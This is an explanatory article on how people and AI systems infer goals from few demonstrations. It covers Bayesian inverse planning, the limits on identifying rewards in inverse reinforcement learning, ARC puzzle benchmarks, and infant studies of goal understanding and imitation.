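# Inferring the goal of a task from few examples: what people and current AI systems can do

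## What is goal inference, and how does it differ from learning to act?

Goal inference means working out the goal of a task or an agent from behaviour, examples or feedback. People do it constantly when they watch each other, and researchers in psychology, robotics and machine learning have tried to write programs that do it too. This is difficult because behaviour alone seldom determines the goal. For example, someone who grasps a mug may be about to drink or may be clearing the table.

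Iacoboni and colleagues (2005), in *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, filmed this case for a brain-imaging study. *Predicting the Future* (2005), a synopsis in the same journal, describes the two settings: a table neatly laid with tea, cream and cookies, and the same table afterwards, with an empty mug, a crumpled napkin and crumbs. Some hands took the mug by the handle and others took it around the rim, but the drinking clips and the cleaning clips had equal numbers of each grip. A viewer therefore could not tell from the hand alone whether the person meant to drink or clean up, but could tell from what was on the table.

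### What reinforcement learning takes for granted

Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. A state describes the situation at one moment: where the person stands, where the mug is, whether there is tea in it. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A reward function R(s, a) attaches a number to what the agent does, and the agent's task is to collect as much of it as possible. Add a description of which state follows which action, and a discount factor γ (a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that makes later rewards count for less), and the result is a Markov decision process. Solving one means finding the policy with the highest expected value of the sum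 R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

In all of this, someone else has already decided what counts as success. A programmer writes the reward function, or a game awards points, and the learner only has to find out how to get more. Someone watching another agent, by contrast, sees its actions but has no access to its rewards (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026, *GRAIL*). The observer gets a demonstration, which is a recorded sequence of states and actions by someone pursuing the goal, without the rewards that would explain it.

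Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, copies demonstrations by fitting a policy that maps each recorded state to the recorded action. The policy need not represent what the actions were for. If the mug was always on the left-hand shelf in the demonstrations and someone moves it to the right, the cloned policy may well keep reaching left, while a learner that had inferred the goal "fetch the mug" could plan a new route. In The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Jordan Alexander (2018) quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who called the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

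The boundary is less sharp in practice than this suggests. A policy cloned from recordings with mugs in many places might also cope with the move, so good behaviour in a new layout is evidence of an inferred goal but not proof. Imitation can also be a component of goal inference. Elhadad and colleagues train one imitation policy per candidate goal, using demonstrations labelled with that goal, and then check which policy best matches a new stretch of behaviour. The policies only copy behaviour, and the information about which goal it serves comes from the labels.

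### Four problems with different evidence

Researchers have given the name "goal inference", or something close to it, to problems that supply the learner with very different things.

| Problem | What the learner has to go on | What it must find |
|---|---|---|
| Goal recognition | Part of an agent's behaviour and a list of candidate goals | The goal on the list that the agent is pursuing |
| Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) | Demonstrations, with no list | A reward function that explains them |
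| Rule inference | A few input–output pairs | The rule that turns each input into its output |
| Goal discovery | The results of its own actions and a rare signal of success | What counts as success |

Goal recognition means choosing an agent's goal from a list after observing some of its actions, which can be hard. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal recognition problem by a planning domain (the possible actions and their effects), an initial state, a finite list of goals, and an ordered sequence of observed actions that may have gaps anywhere. In the paper's problems from Blocks World, a toy domain about stacking blocks, the list holds about 20 goals on average, and at the sparsest setting the recogniser sees fewer than two actions.

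Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a goal without starting from a list of candidates. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example where this is useful, because a driver trades off many things at once and can demonstrate the trade-off far more easily than write it down. Every possible reward function is a candidate, even one that is zero everywhere and makes all behaviour equally good, so how much any set of demonstrations can rule out is a serious mathematical question.

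In rule inference, the solver works out the aim of a task, with no actor to observe. The best-known test is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that share one hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes one such rule: extend the green line until it meets the red line, turning whenever it hits a wall. A few pairs can easily fit more than one rule, which *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) calls task ambiguity. The solver then has to guess which rule the puzzle's maker had in mind.

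In goal discovery, the agent gets no examples either. In the games of ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the agent the objective, and a level ends when it meets the win condition. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) illustrates what an agent has to work out from the screen with the game FT09, in which small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The designers checked that a million steps of random play would not beat any level after the introductory one.

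Formally, this is reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, since a win signal is a reward. The difference comes from the scoring. ARC Prize Foundation counts the actions an agent needs the first time it plays a game and compares that count with people's. A program that must win many times before its policy improves will use too many actions to score well. To get a good score, an agent has to guess what winning consists of, and it has to make much of that guess before its first win.

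### Bayes' rule for goals

The mathematics is cleanest for goal recognition. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, start from the idea that planning turns goals into actions, so that an observer with a model of planning can run it backwards. With g for a candidate goal, the calculation is

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the observer has seen the actions. P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before that. P(aₜ | sₜ, g) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with goal g, in state sₜ at step t, would take the observed action aₜ. The symbol ∏ multiplies the likelihoods over all the steps, and ∝ means "proportional to". The observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal, then divides each result by their total so that the posteriors add up to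 1.

The likelihood needs a theory of how people act. The usual choice assumes that they mostly do what serves the goal, with some slips:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a))

Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on towards g. In the mazes shown to people in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), each straight step subtracts 1 from the value and each diagonal step subtracts √2, until the goal is reached, so Q_g is roughly minus the length of the remaining path. The exponential function exp turns these values into positive weights, and dividing by the sum over all actions available in s turns the weights into probabilities. β sets how reliably the person chooses better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely whatever the goal, so watching the person gives no information about the goal. Suppose a step in the wrong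 direction adds two steps to the path, one out and one back. The right step is then exp(2β) times as probable as the wrong one, which is about 2.7 times at β = 0.5 and about 55 times at β = 2. Researchers call this the noisy-rational or Boltzmann model.

A person gets up from a chair to fetch a cup, a book or a phone, and an observer considers the three equally likely at first. The cup and the book are at opposite ends of one shelf, and the phone is behind the chair. The person steps towards the shelf. That step has likelihood 0.8 if the goal is the cup, 0.8 if it is the book and 0.1 if it is the phone. (A β of about 1.04 gives these figures if there are three directions to choose from and a wrong step adds two extra steps.) The posteriors are now 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so the phone is unlikely, but the observer still has no reason to prefer the cup to the book. Next the person turns towards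 the cup's end of the shelf, with likelihoods 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying the likelihoods of the two moves gives 0.64, 0.08 and 0.01 for the three goals, and dividing by their sum, 0.73, gives posteriors of about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01.

So an action can be evidence about some goals without helping to tell others apart. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a head chef sends a cook for two eggs, which could be a step towards either a frittata or a soufflé. When people in their study watched a path through a maze, they rated two goals about equally while the path was the shortest route to both, and settled on one once a step favoured it.

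The result in the example depended partly on the equal priors. Suppose the observer knows that this person fetches the book eight times as often as the cup or the phone. The priors are then 0.1 for the cup, 0.8 for the book and 0.1 for the phone, and after the same two steps the cup and the book each have a probability of about 0.50. Modellers choose different priors. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) gives every hypothesis the same prior, while *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) makes nearby goals more probable than distant ones. When the observer has seen only one or two actions, the choice of prior can determine which goal they infer.

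The likelihood is also a simplification, and its errors sometimes matter. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2021) argues that the Boltzmann model covers slips in single actions but leaves out mistaken plans and mistaken goals. Habits can also mislead an observer who doesn't know about them. Elhadad and colleagues imagine someone who always walks to the grocer's through a park to the north, although an eastward route is just as quick. One morning this person sets off east, which is also the way to work. An observer who assumes people take shortest paths will consider the grocer's and the workplace equally likely, while an observer who knows the habit will consider the workplace more likely.

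The same rule applies, with some changes, to the other problems. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) treat g as a reward function and compute a probability distribution over possible reward functions. For rule inference, one can replace each action with an output grid and ask how probable that grid would be under a given rule. Goal discovery needs a bigger change because the only actions available are the agent's own, and they are not evidence of the goal, since the agent does not know it. The evidence has to come from how the environment looks and how it responds.

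### Two meanings of "few"

A claim that a system infers goals from few examples can mean that it needs few examples of the new task, however much earlier training it had, or that it needs little training of any kind. Nearly all the systems that researchers call few-shot are few-shot only in the first sense.

The standard usage of "zero-shot", "one-shot" and "few-shot" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, explains that the terms count the demonstrations the model receives when it is used, and deliberately leave open whether it learns the task at that point or recognises something from its training. The GPT-3 paper does not settle this question and suggests that the answer may vary from task to task. Other fields also use the terms without counting earlier training. Gusmão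 and colleagues call their test zero-shot because the prompt contains no solved examples, although the models draw on their pretraining. Elhadad and colleagues call their inference "one-shot", although they first train a policy for every goal on the list.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell how new a task is to a model. ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on puzzles whose colours were given only as integers. The model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC's colour code does, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The foundation takes this as a strong sign that the training data included a lot of ARC material.

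Few-shot learning in the second sense is rare, and Liao and Gu's CompressARC is one of the clearest attempts at it. It is a network with 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It trains from scratch on each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle for about 20 minutes, using that puzzle alone, and looks for the shortest description that reproduces the given grids, on the principle that a short description has probably captured the rule. It solves 20% of the public evaluation puzzles. A more conventional network under the same one-puzzle restriction solved 0.75%. OpenAI's o3, which was trained on internet-scale data, scored 87.5% in 2024 on a different set of puzzles.

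That last figure suggests where CompressARC's ability comes from. Liao and Gu engineered the network by hand so that, for instance, swapping two colours or rotating a grid changes the answer in the corresponding way. They used ARC's training puzzles to guide the design, so it reflects what they learned from those puzzles even though the program itself had seen almost no data. People also draw on earlier experience. The GPT-3 paper notes that it is unclear what humans learn from scratch and what they learn from earlier demonstrations, and an adult who sees at a glance why a hand is reaching for a mug has had decades of watching people do similar things.

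## How much can a few demonstrations reveal in principle?

A learner with no earlier experience of people can rely only on the demonstrations, and even an unlimited number of the same kind usually fits many different goals. Demonstrations in a changed setting often help narrow down the goal, and how many a learner needs depends heavily on who chooses the changes.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

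Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. Take a reward R(s) that depends only on the state, and let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the demonstrator can expect from state s onwards. The demonstrator's policy π is optimal if, in every state, no other action leads to better next states on average. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a set of lecture slides, writes the condition in matrix form:

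(P_a − P_π)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≤ 0 for every action a

P_π is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrator's policy. P_a is the same table for someone who takes action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. Since V = R + γP_πV, (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals V. The left-hand side is therefore the expected value of the next state after action a, minus the expected value of the next state after the demonstrator's own action. The reward of the current state cancels because the demonstrator collects it whatever they do next.

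A reward of zero everywhere makes V zero everywhere, so both sides of the condition are zero and it holds for any policy. The other solutions are less trivial but do little more to identify the goal. Suppose the person in the fetching example stands before the shelf, with the cup at the left end and the book at the right. They can walk to either end and then stay there, and they walk left. The condition reduces to R(left) ≥ R(right). Rewards of 1 for the left end and 0 for the right satisfy it, as do rewards of 0 for the left and −1 for the right. The person may want the cup, or may only want to avoid the book.

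Ng and Russell's remedy is to pick the reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin, within some limit on the size of rewards. An optional penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is small, this method assigns 1 to the left end and −1 to the right end. The learner would conclude that the person dislikes the book as much as they like the cup, but one walk to the left is no evidence of that. The answer is definite because of the selection rule rather than the behaviour.

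### Rewards that cancel out along the way

Some changes to a reward function make no difference to behaviour in any environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a large family of them, now known as potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. Then add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

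γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted sum of these additions is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and later terms cancel in the same way. In a finite environment, the remainder shrinks to zero as the path gets longer, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This amount depends only on where the path starts, so it is the same for every policy from a given start and does not change how the policies rank.

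Suppose γ is 0.9, the spot halfway to the shelf has potential 5, and the starting point and the shelf have potential 0. Reaching the halfway spot then earns an extra 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. The step from there to the shelf earns an extra 0 − 5 = −5, which discounting turns into −4.5, so the two extra rewards cancel. One could describe this person as someone who likes reaching the middle of the room and dislikes leaving it, and that description would predict exactly the same walk as "wants the cup".

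Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward, apart from shaping and multiplication by a positive number, may alter the best policy in some environment unless one assumes more about the environment. In a single known environment, many other changes leave the best policy the same, so a learner who has watched someone in only one environment faces more ambiguity than shaping alone produces.

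### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues this ambiguity for several kinds of data. It assumes infinite data from one known environment and a correct model of how people produce the data. The table gives some of its results. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, and a fragment is any finite stretch of one.

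| Unlimited data of this kind | What the data leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Every best action of a perfect planner, in every state | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best |
| Action probabilities of a noisy (Boltzmann) planner | Shaping, and how reward divides among the possible outcomes of an action |
| Exact total reward of whole trajectories | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and rewards for moves that no trajectory can reach |
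| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for moves that no trajectory can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only rewards for impossible moves |

A noisy planner reveals more than a perfect one because its rate of mistakes depends on how much the choice matters. A perfect planner takes the cup every time, whether it prefers the cup to the book slightly or greatly. A noisy planner with β = 1 takes the cup about 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the book, and about 95% of the time if it is worth 3 more. Skalse and colleagues found the same pattern in comparisons, where noiseless judgements reveal only the direction of a preference but noisy ones also reveal its size. They warn that this depends on the exact form of the noise. It also depends on knowing β, since a person with β = 0.5 and a difference of 2 would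 choose the cup as often as a person with β = 1 and a difference of 1.

Demonstrations can't always reveal how reward is divided among outcomes. For example, a drawer holds a cup on half of all days and a book on the other half, and nobody can tell which before opening it. If a cup is worth 10 and a book 0, opening the drawer is worth 5 on average. It is also worth 5 if a book is worth 10 and a cup 0. An observer therefore can't learn which object is valued by watching someone decide whether to open the drawer, however often they do it.

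This ambiguity doesn't matter if the learner will only ever act in the same environment and wants only to act well there. Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Most of the data sources they studied meet this condition when the use is finding an optimal policy in the environment the data came from. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. If the drawer now always holds a cup, opening it is worth 10 in the first case and 0 in the second. Any pair of values for the cup and the book that averages 5 would fit the old behaviour, including 20 for the cup and −10 for the book, so the old data put no limit on what opening the drawer is worth now.

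Their theorem on transfer generalizes the drawer example. If an action's outcome probabilities differ in the new environment, then for any value we choose, some reward function fits all the old data and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. The result requires allowing rewards to depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the state and the action. Without this, the drawer problem disappears, but the ambiguity from shaping remains.

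### Moving the cup

The fetching example shows the same difficulty with ordinary goals. Suppose an observer considers two possibilities: the person wants the cup, or the person wants whatever stands at the left end of the shelf. While the cup stays at the left end, both goals predict the same actions with the same probabilities. By Bayes' rule for goals, the odds after some demonstrations are

P(cup | actions) / P(left | actions) = P(cup) / P(left) × ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, cup) / P(aₜ | sₜ, left)

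Every factor in the product is 1, so these demonstrations never change the observer's odds. An observer who starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the cup will still have odds of 9 to 1 after a thousand demonstrations.

Now someone swaps the cup and the book while the person watches. With the likelihoods from the earlier example, a step towards the right end has probability 0.8 if the goal is the cup and 0.1 if the goal is the left end. One such step moves even odds to 8 to 1 in favour of the cup, and a second moves them to 64 to 1. A single demonstration is now enough to distinguish the two goals, which even a thousand could not do in the old arrangement.

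The choice of swap depends on which goals it needs to separate. Carrying the entire shelf across the room would separate "the cup" from "the thing by the window" but not from "the thing on the left". If the cup is red, swapping it with a blue book cannot separate "the cup" from "the red thing". Even with well-chosen swaps and no mistakes, singling out one goal from 1,000 takes at least ten demonstrations if each can end in only two ways, because each then divides the candidate goals into at most two groups. Ten is enough only if each arrangement splits the remaining candidates roughly in half.

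*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) applies a similar procedure to rewards. In its example, changing the environment shows the learner that a second place, y, is rewarding as well as x. Another change shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If γ is 0.9 and each place gives its reward once, x is worth at most about 2.1 times as much as y. A learner can thus measure how much someone wants a thing by varying how far they must go for it.

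Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much variation is enough for a noisy planner. Write λ for the strength of the noise, T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and v for any function of the state. The rewards that produce a policy π are then exactly

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

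where Σ adds over the possible next states. The learner can choose v freely, and each choice gives a different reward with the same behaviour. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent ones, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each state.

A second policy from the same person, under the same reward but a different discount factor, supplies 300 more numbers, making 600 observed numbers for 400 unknown ones. Cao and colleagues prove that the learner can then recover the reward up to a constant, given suitable conditions on the environment. Two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities also work. They describe the underlying difficulty as separating what a person gets from an action now from what the person expects to get later. Becoming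 more impatient, or facing a different route to the same place, changes what the person expects to get later but not what they get now. Changing a real person's patience is hard, so in practice a learner would have to rely on changes of environment.

### How many demonstrations does it take?

These results assume that the learner knows the probability of every action in every state, which takes many observations to estimate. If someone takes the cup in 8 of 10 free choices between the cup and the book, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 49% to 94%. Those ten choices barely establish that the person prefers the cup, and they give almost no information about how strong the preference is.

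Skalse and colleagues leave the question of how much information finite data sets contain to future work. Others have studied particular cases. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) credits Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) with working out how many samples IRL needs when the demonstrator's policy is optimal. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives the most useful bounds for a question about "few" examples, because they show how much depends on who chooses the tasks.

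In this set-up, a person has the same background reward in every task, such as one for driving courteously, and each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking. The learner tries to infer the background reward. If it can design the tasks, it builds an environment where the person can either stay in the current state or move to a reference state whose reward is zero. It then adds a known bonus or penalty for staying and observes whether the person stays. Someone who stays despite a penalty of 0.5 must value the state at 0.5 or more. Each task halves the range of possible values, so four tasks narrow a value between −1 and 1 to within 0.1.

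The number four does not grow with the number of states, because a "demonstration" here covers the person's behaviour from every state at once. If people can show only one path at a time, ten unknown states need at least 40 paths.

The count is much less favourable when the learner has to take tasks as they come. Amin and colleagues let an adversary choose them. The learner proposes a policy for each, and the person gives a demonstration only when that policy falls short by more than some tolerance ε. The learner keeps a region of possible rewards, acts on the centre of it, and cuts the region roughly in half after each mistake. With d unknown numbers, the mistakes cannot exceed

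2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this upper bound comes to about 1,065 mistakes. It covers the worst case, and ordinary tasks may produce far fewer. Amin and colleagues also prove that with hard enough tasks, every algorithm makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d. A learner can also stop making mistakes without knowing the reward. For example, if every task is the same, it can keep copying the first demonstration.

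A helpful teacher can convey a goal with fewer demonstrations than a learner needs when the learner chooses them or they come up at random. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest set such a teacher needs. The teacher can leave out whatever the learner could deduce. Suppose the demonstrator has a strict order of preference among ten objects, and each demonstration is an error-free choice between two of them. There are 45 pairs, but the teacher needs to show only the nine that are neighbours in the order, since the other 36 follow from those. A learner who chooses the pairs needs at least 22 in the worst case, because 21 yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish between all 3,628,800 possible orders. If the pairs come up at random, the learner needs an average of about 127 choices to see all nine neighbouring pairs.

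Nine instead of 127 is a large reduction, and the learner needs no prior experience to benefit from it. But it requires a teacher who knows the order and which choices are informative. Most people a learner might watch are fetching cups for their own purposes and have no reason to rearrange the shelf first to make their choices informative.

### When the demonstrator may be mistaken

Everything so far assumes that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns goals into actions, up to some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill and biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R) = π, and has to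 infer both R and p from it.

Any reward whatever is then possible, since for every R there is some planner that turns it into the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann construct several pairs that always work. For a person who walks to the shelf and takes the cup, these are:

- The person wants nothing, and follows a fixed script that would be the same whatever they wanted.
- The person wants each individual movement for its own sake, and makes it because it is rewarding at that moment.
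- The person hates each of those movements, and always chooses whatever is worst at that moment.
- The person wants the opposite of what a sensible observer would suppose, and plans as if every reward had its sign reversed.

Moving the cup does not help here, because the learner in this argument already knows what the person would do in every state, including states in which the cup has moved, and all four descriptions fit that behaviour. This problem is worse than the ambiguity of the left shelf, and the resulting mistake could be large. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever policy the learner adopts, some reward that fits the behaviour would make that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

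The paper's main result is that preferring simple explanations does not rule out these descriptions, even though they sound contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The script, the love of each movement and the hatred of each movement each add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are about as simple as any pair can be.

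A realistic account of a human being is probably much longer. It has to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers had this effect, which seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture, with qualitative support, that such an account needs information that is not in the policy, partly because people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what counts as rational. The mathematical part of their argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could give the true account the shortest description.

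A preference for simpler explanations can still separate the sensible account from the reversed one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the reversed pair has the same complexity as the original to within a constant, but even a small constant can matter. A prior based on complexity commonly halves the probability for every extra bit of program, so if reversing both parts took ten extra bits, the sensible account would be about 1,000 times as probable as its reversal. The script is the more serious alternative, because under the same prior its probability relative to a realistic account would double for every bit that account needs to describe human bias.

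### Are modest assumptions enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann expect that a few assumptions about planners and rewards, together with enough data, might reveal a person's goals where a preference for simple explanations cannot. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour, and observation alone cannot supply them. Two quite weak assumptions are enough to remove all four odd descriptions. The assumption that people's actions tend to serve their goals rules out the script, the hatred of every movement and the reversed planner, and the assumption that goals concern outcomes, such as having a cup, rules out the love of each movement.

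Ordinary errors are harder to deal with. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.9 that the person's goal is the cup and 0.1 that it is the left end. Someone has moved the cup to the right end without telling the person, who takes two steps to the left. Under the noisy-rational model, each step has a likelihood of 0.1 if the person wants the cup, since it would be a slip, and 0.8 if the person wants the left end. The probability of the cup falls from 0.9 to 0.12. The observer becomes fairly confident of the wrong goal because the person's error was consistent, while the model treats errors as random.

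The observer can correct the simpler model's error by treating the person's steps as evidence of what they believe as well as what they want. Suppose the observer splits the 0.9 into 0.6 for "wants the cup and knows where it is" and 0.3 for "wants the cup and thinks it is still on the left". After the same two steps, the total probability that the person wants the cup is about 0.76. If the person then sees the book, turns round and heads for the right end, it rises to about 0.96.

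So the reply succeeds here only because the observer had thought of out-of-date beliefs in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that infers particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, alongside preferences, but the learner can find only biases that were specified beforehand. The positive results on identification have a similar limit. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, the earlier papers in that literature all assume that people discount the future by a constant factor per step. A person whose impatience is greatest for short delays does not fit that assumption, and may plan to do something tomorrow and then put it off.

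Another reply is that a learner can do as well as the expert without finding the true reward. Abbeel and Ng say that their method may not recover it. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed or its distance from other cars, with unknown weights w. Let μ be the average discounted total of each feature under a policy. The policy's value is then w · μ, so a learner whose totals match the expert's does as well as the expert whatever the weights are. If the totals differ by at most ε, and w has length at most 1, the values also differ by at most ε.

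This is a strong guarantee for the environment in which the expert gave the demonstrations. With the cup fixed on the left, "hand at the cup" and "hand at the left end" always have equal totals, so a learner can match both without knowing which one matters. After the swap it has to choose, and if it has put all the weight on the left end, it will bring the book. To be good enough for later tasks, a reward must still lead to the right behavior under the kinds of change those tasks will bring, and a learner cannot usually check this from the demonstrations it already has.

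Both replies therefore work best for short, familiar tasks, where few errors are plausible and each new situation resembles the last. They help much less when a system must work out what someone wants in general, across situations that neither has met. The same mathematical limits apply when people judge what others want, yet their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone.

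## How do people infer goals from so little?

Psychologists have looked for the assumptions that let people agree about what an action is for, especially in infants, who have had little time to learn them. Most experiments measure looking time. An infant watches one event repeatedly, then sees new ones, and tends to look longer at those that break an expectation.

### Objects, obstacles and effort

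In *Infants Selectively Encode the Goal Object of an Actor's Reach*, Amanda Woodward (1998) ran a version of the cup-and-book swap with infants. The review *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes the procedure. A hand repeatedly reached over a table with two toys on it and grasped the same one, until the infant's looking time fell to a set level. Then the toys switched places, and the hand reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place.

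Infants looked longer when the hand took the other toy. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) points out that they did so even though this reach went in the familiar direction and so looked more like the earlier ones. Woodward found the effect at 9 and 6 months, and more weakly at 5 months. It did not appear when a rod touched the toy instead of a hand.

As with the cup at the left end of the shelf, the infants could not have learned from repetition alone whether the toy or its place mattered, so they must already have favoured objects over places.

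The effect is absent when infants first see only one toy and a second is added at the test. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* gives two possible reasons. Infants may not see a goal when the hand had nothing to choose between, or they may see the goal but not know how the person feels about the new toy. The study gave infants a different cue, the agent's persistence, and concluded that they can reason about a goal without knowing what the agent prefers. According to *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, infants also identify a goal more easily if the action is repeated, reaches the same end by different paths, or has a visible effect.

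*Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (György Gergely and colleagues, 1995) tested whether infants expect efficient action. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants looked longer when the small circle needlessly made the same jump than when it went straight across. Infants who had seen the circle jump with nothing in its way from the start had no clear expectation about what it would do next.

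Other laboratories have found the basic effect with people, puppets and shapes. The evidence about inefficient agents is less consistent. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) cites a later study in which infants did expect a previously inefficient agent to become efficient once a new obstacle appeared. So it is unclear whether infants expect every agent to be efficient or only those that have already acted efficiently.

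The effort someone accepts to reach a goal is evidence of how much they want it. Shari Liu and colleagues (2017) tested whether infants make this inference in *Ten-Month-Old Infants Infer the Value of Goals from the Costs of Actions*, with 80 infants over three experiments. An agent cleared a medium obstacle to reach one object but gave up at a high one. For a second object, it cleared a low obstacle but gave up at a medium one. When both objects were then available, infants looked longer if the agent went to the second. Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) later adapted the design for machines in *AGENT*.

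The agent must value the first object enough to make a medium jump for it, and must value the second too little to do so. This is the same method as adding a known penalty to find out how much someone values a state. The infants needed only four kinds of event to rank the two objects.

### Copying and helping

Imitation provides another kind of evidence, because a child who understands a goal can choose a different way of reaching it. In *Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 27 infants, aged 14 months, an adult switching on a light with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free on the table, and others saw her do it while her hands were holding a blanket around her. When the infants had a turn, 69% of those who had seen her hands free used their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied. *What’s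 Special about Human Imitation* gives the usual interpretation that infants consider what constrained the adult, and infer that if her hands were free, she must have had a reason to use her head.

This interpretation has not held up well. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) changed which parts of the scene stood out and got the opposite pattern. They concluded that distraction explains the original result better than reasoning does.

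Paulus and colleagues (2011) proposed that infants copy a movement when it matches what their own bodies can do, and that a 14-month-old needs both hands on the table to lean that far forward. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* reports an added condition in which the adult's hands rested on two balls on the table. Her hands were arguably occupied, so the rational account predicts little copying. But infants copied most often in this condition and in the original one with free hands. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) reply in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that Paulus and colleagues' results have other explanations too.

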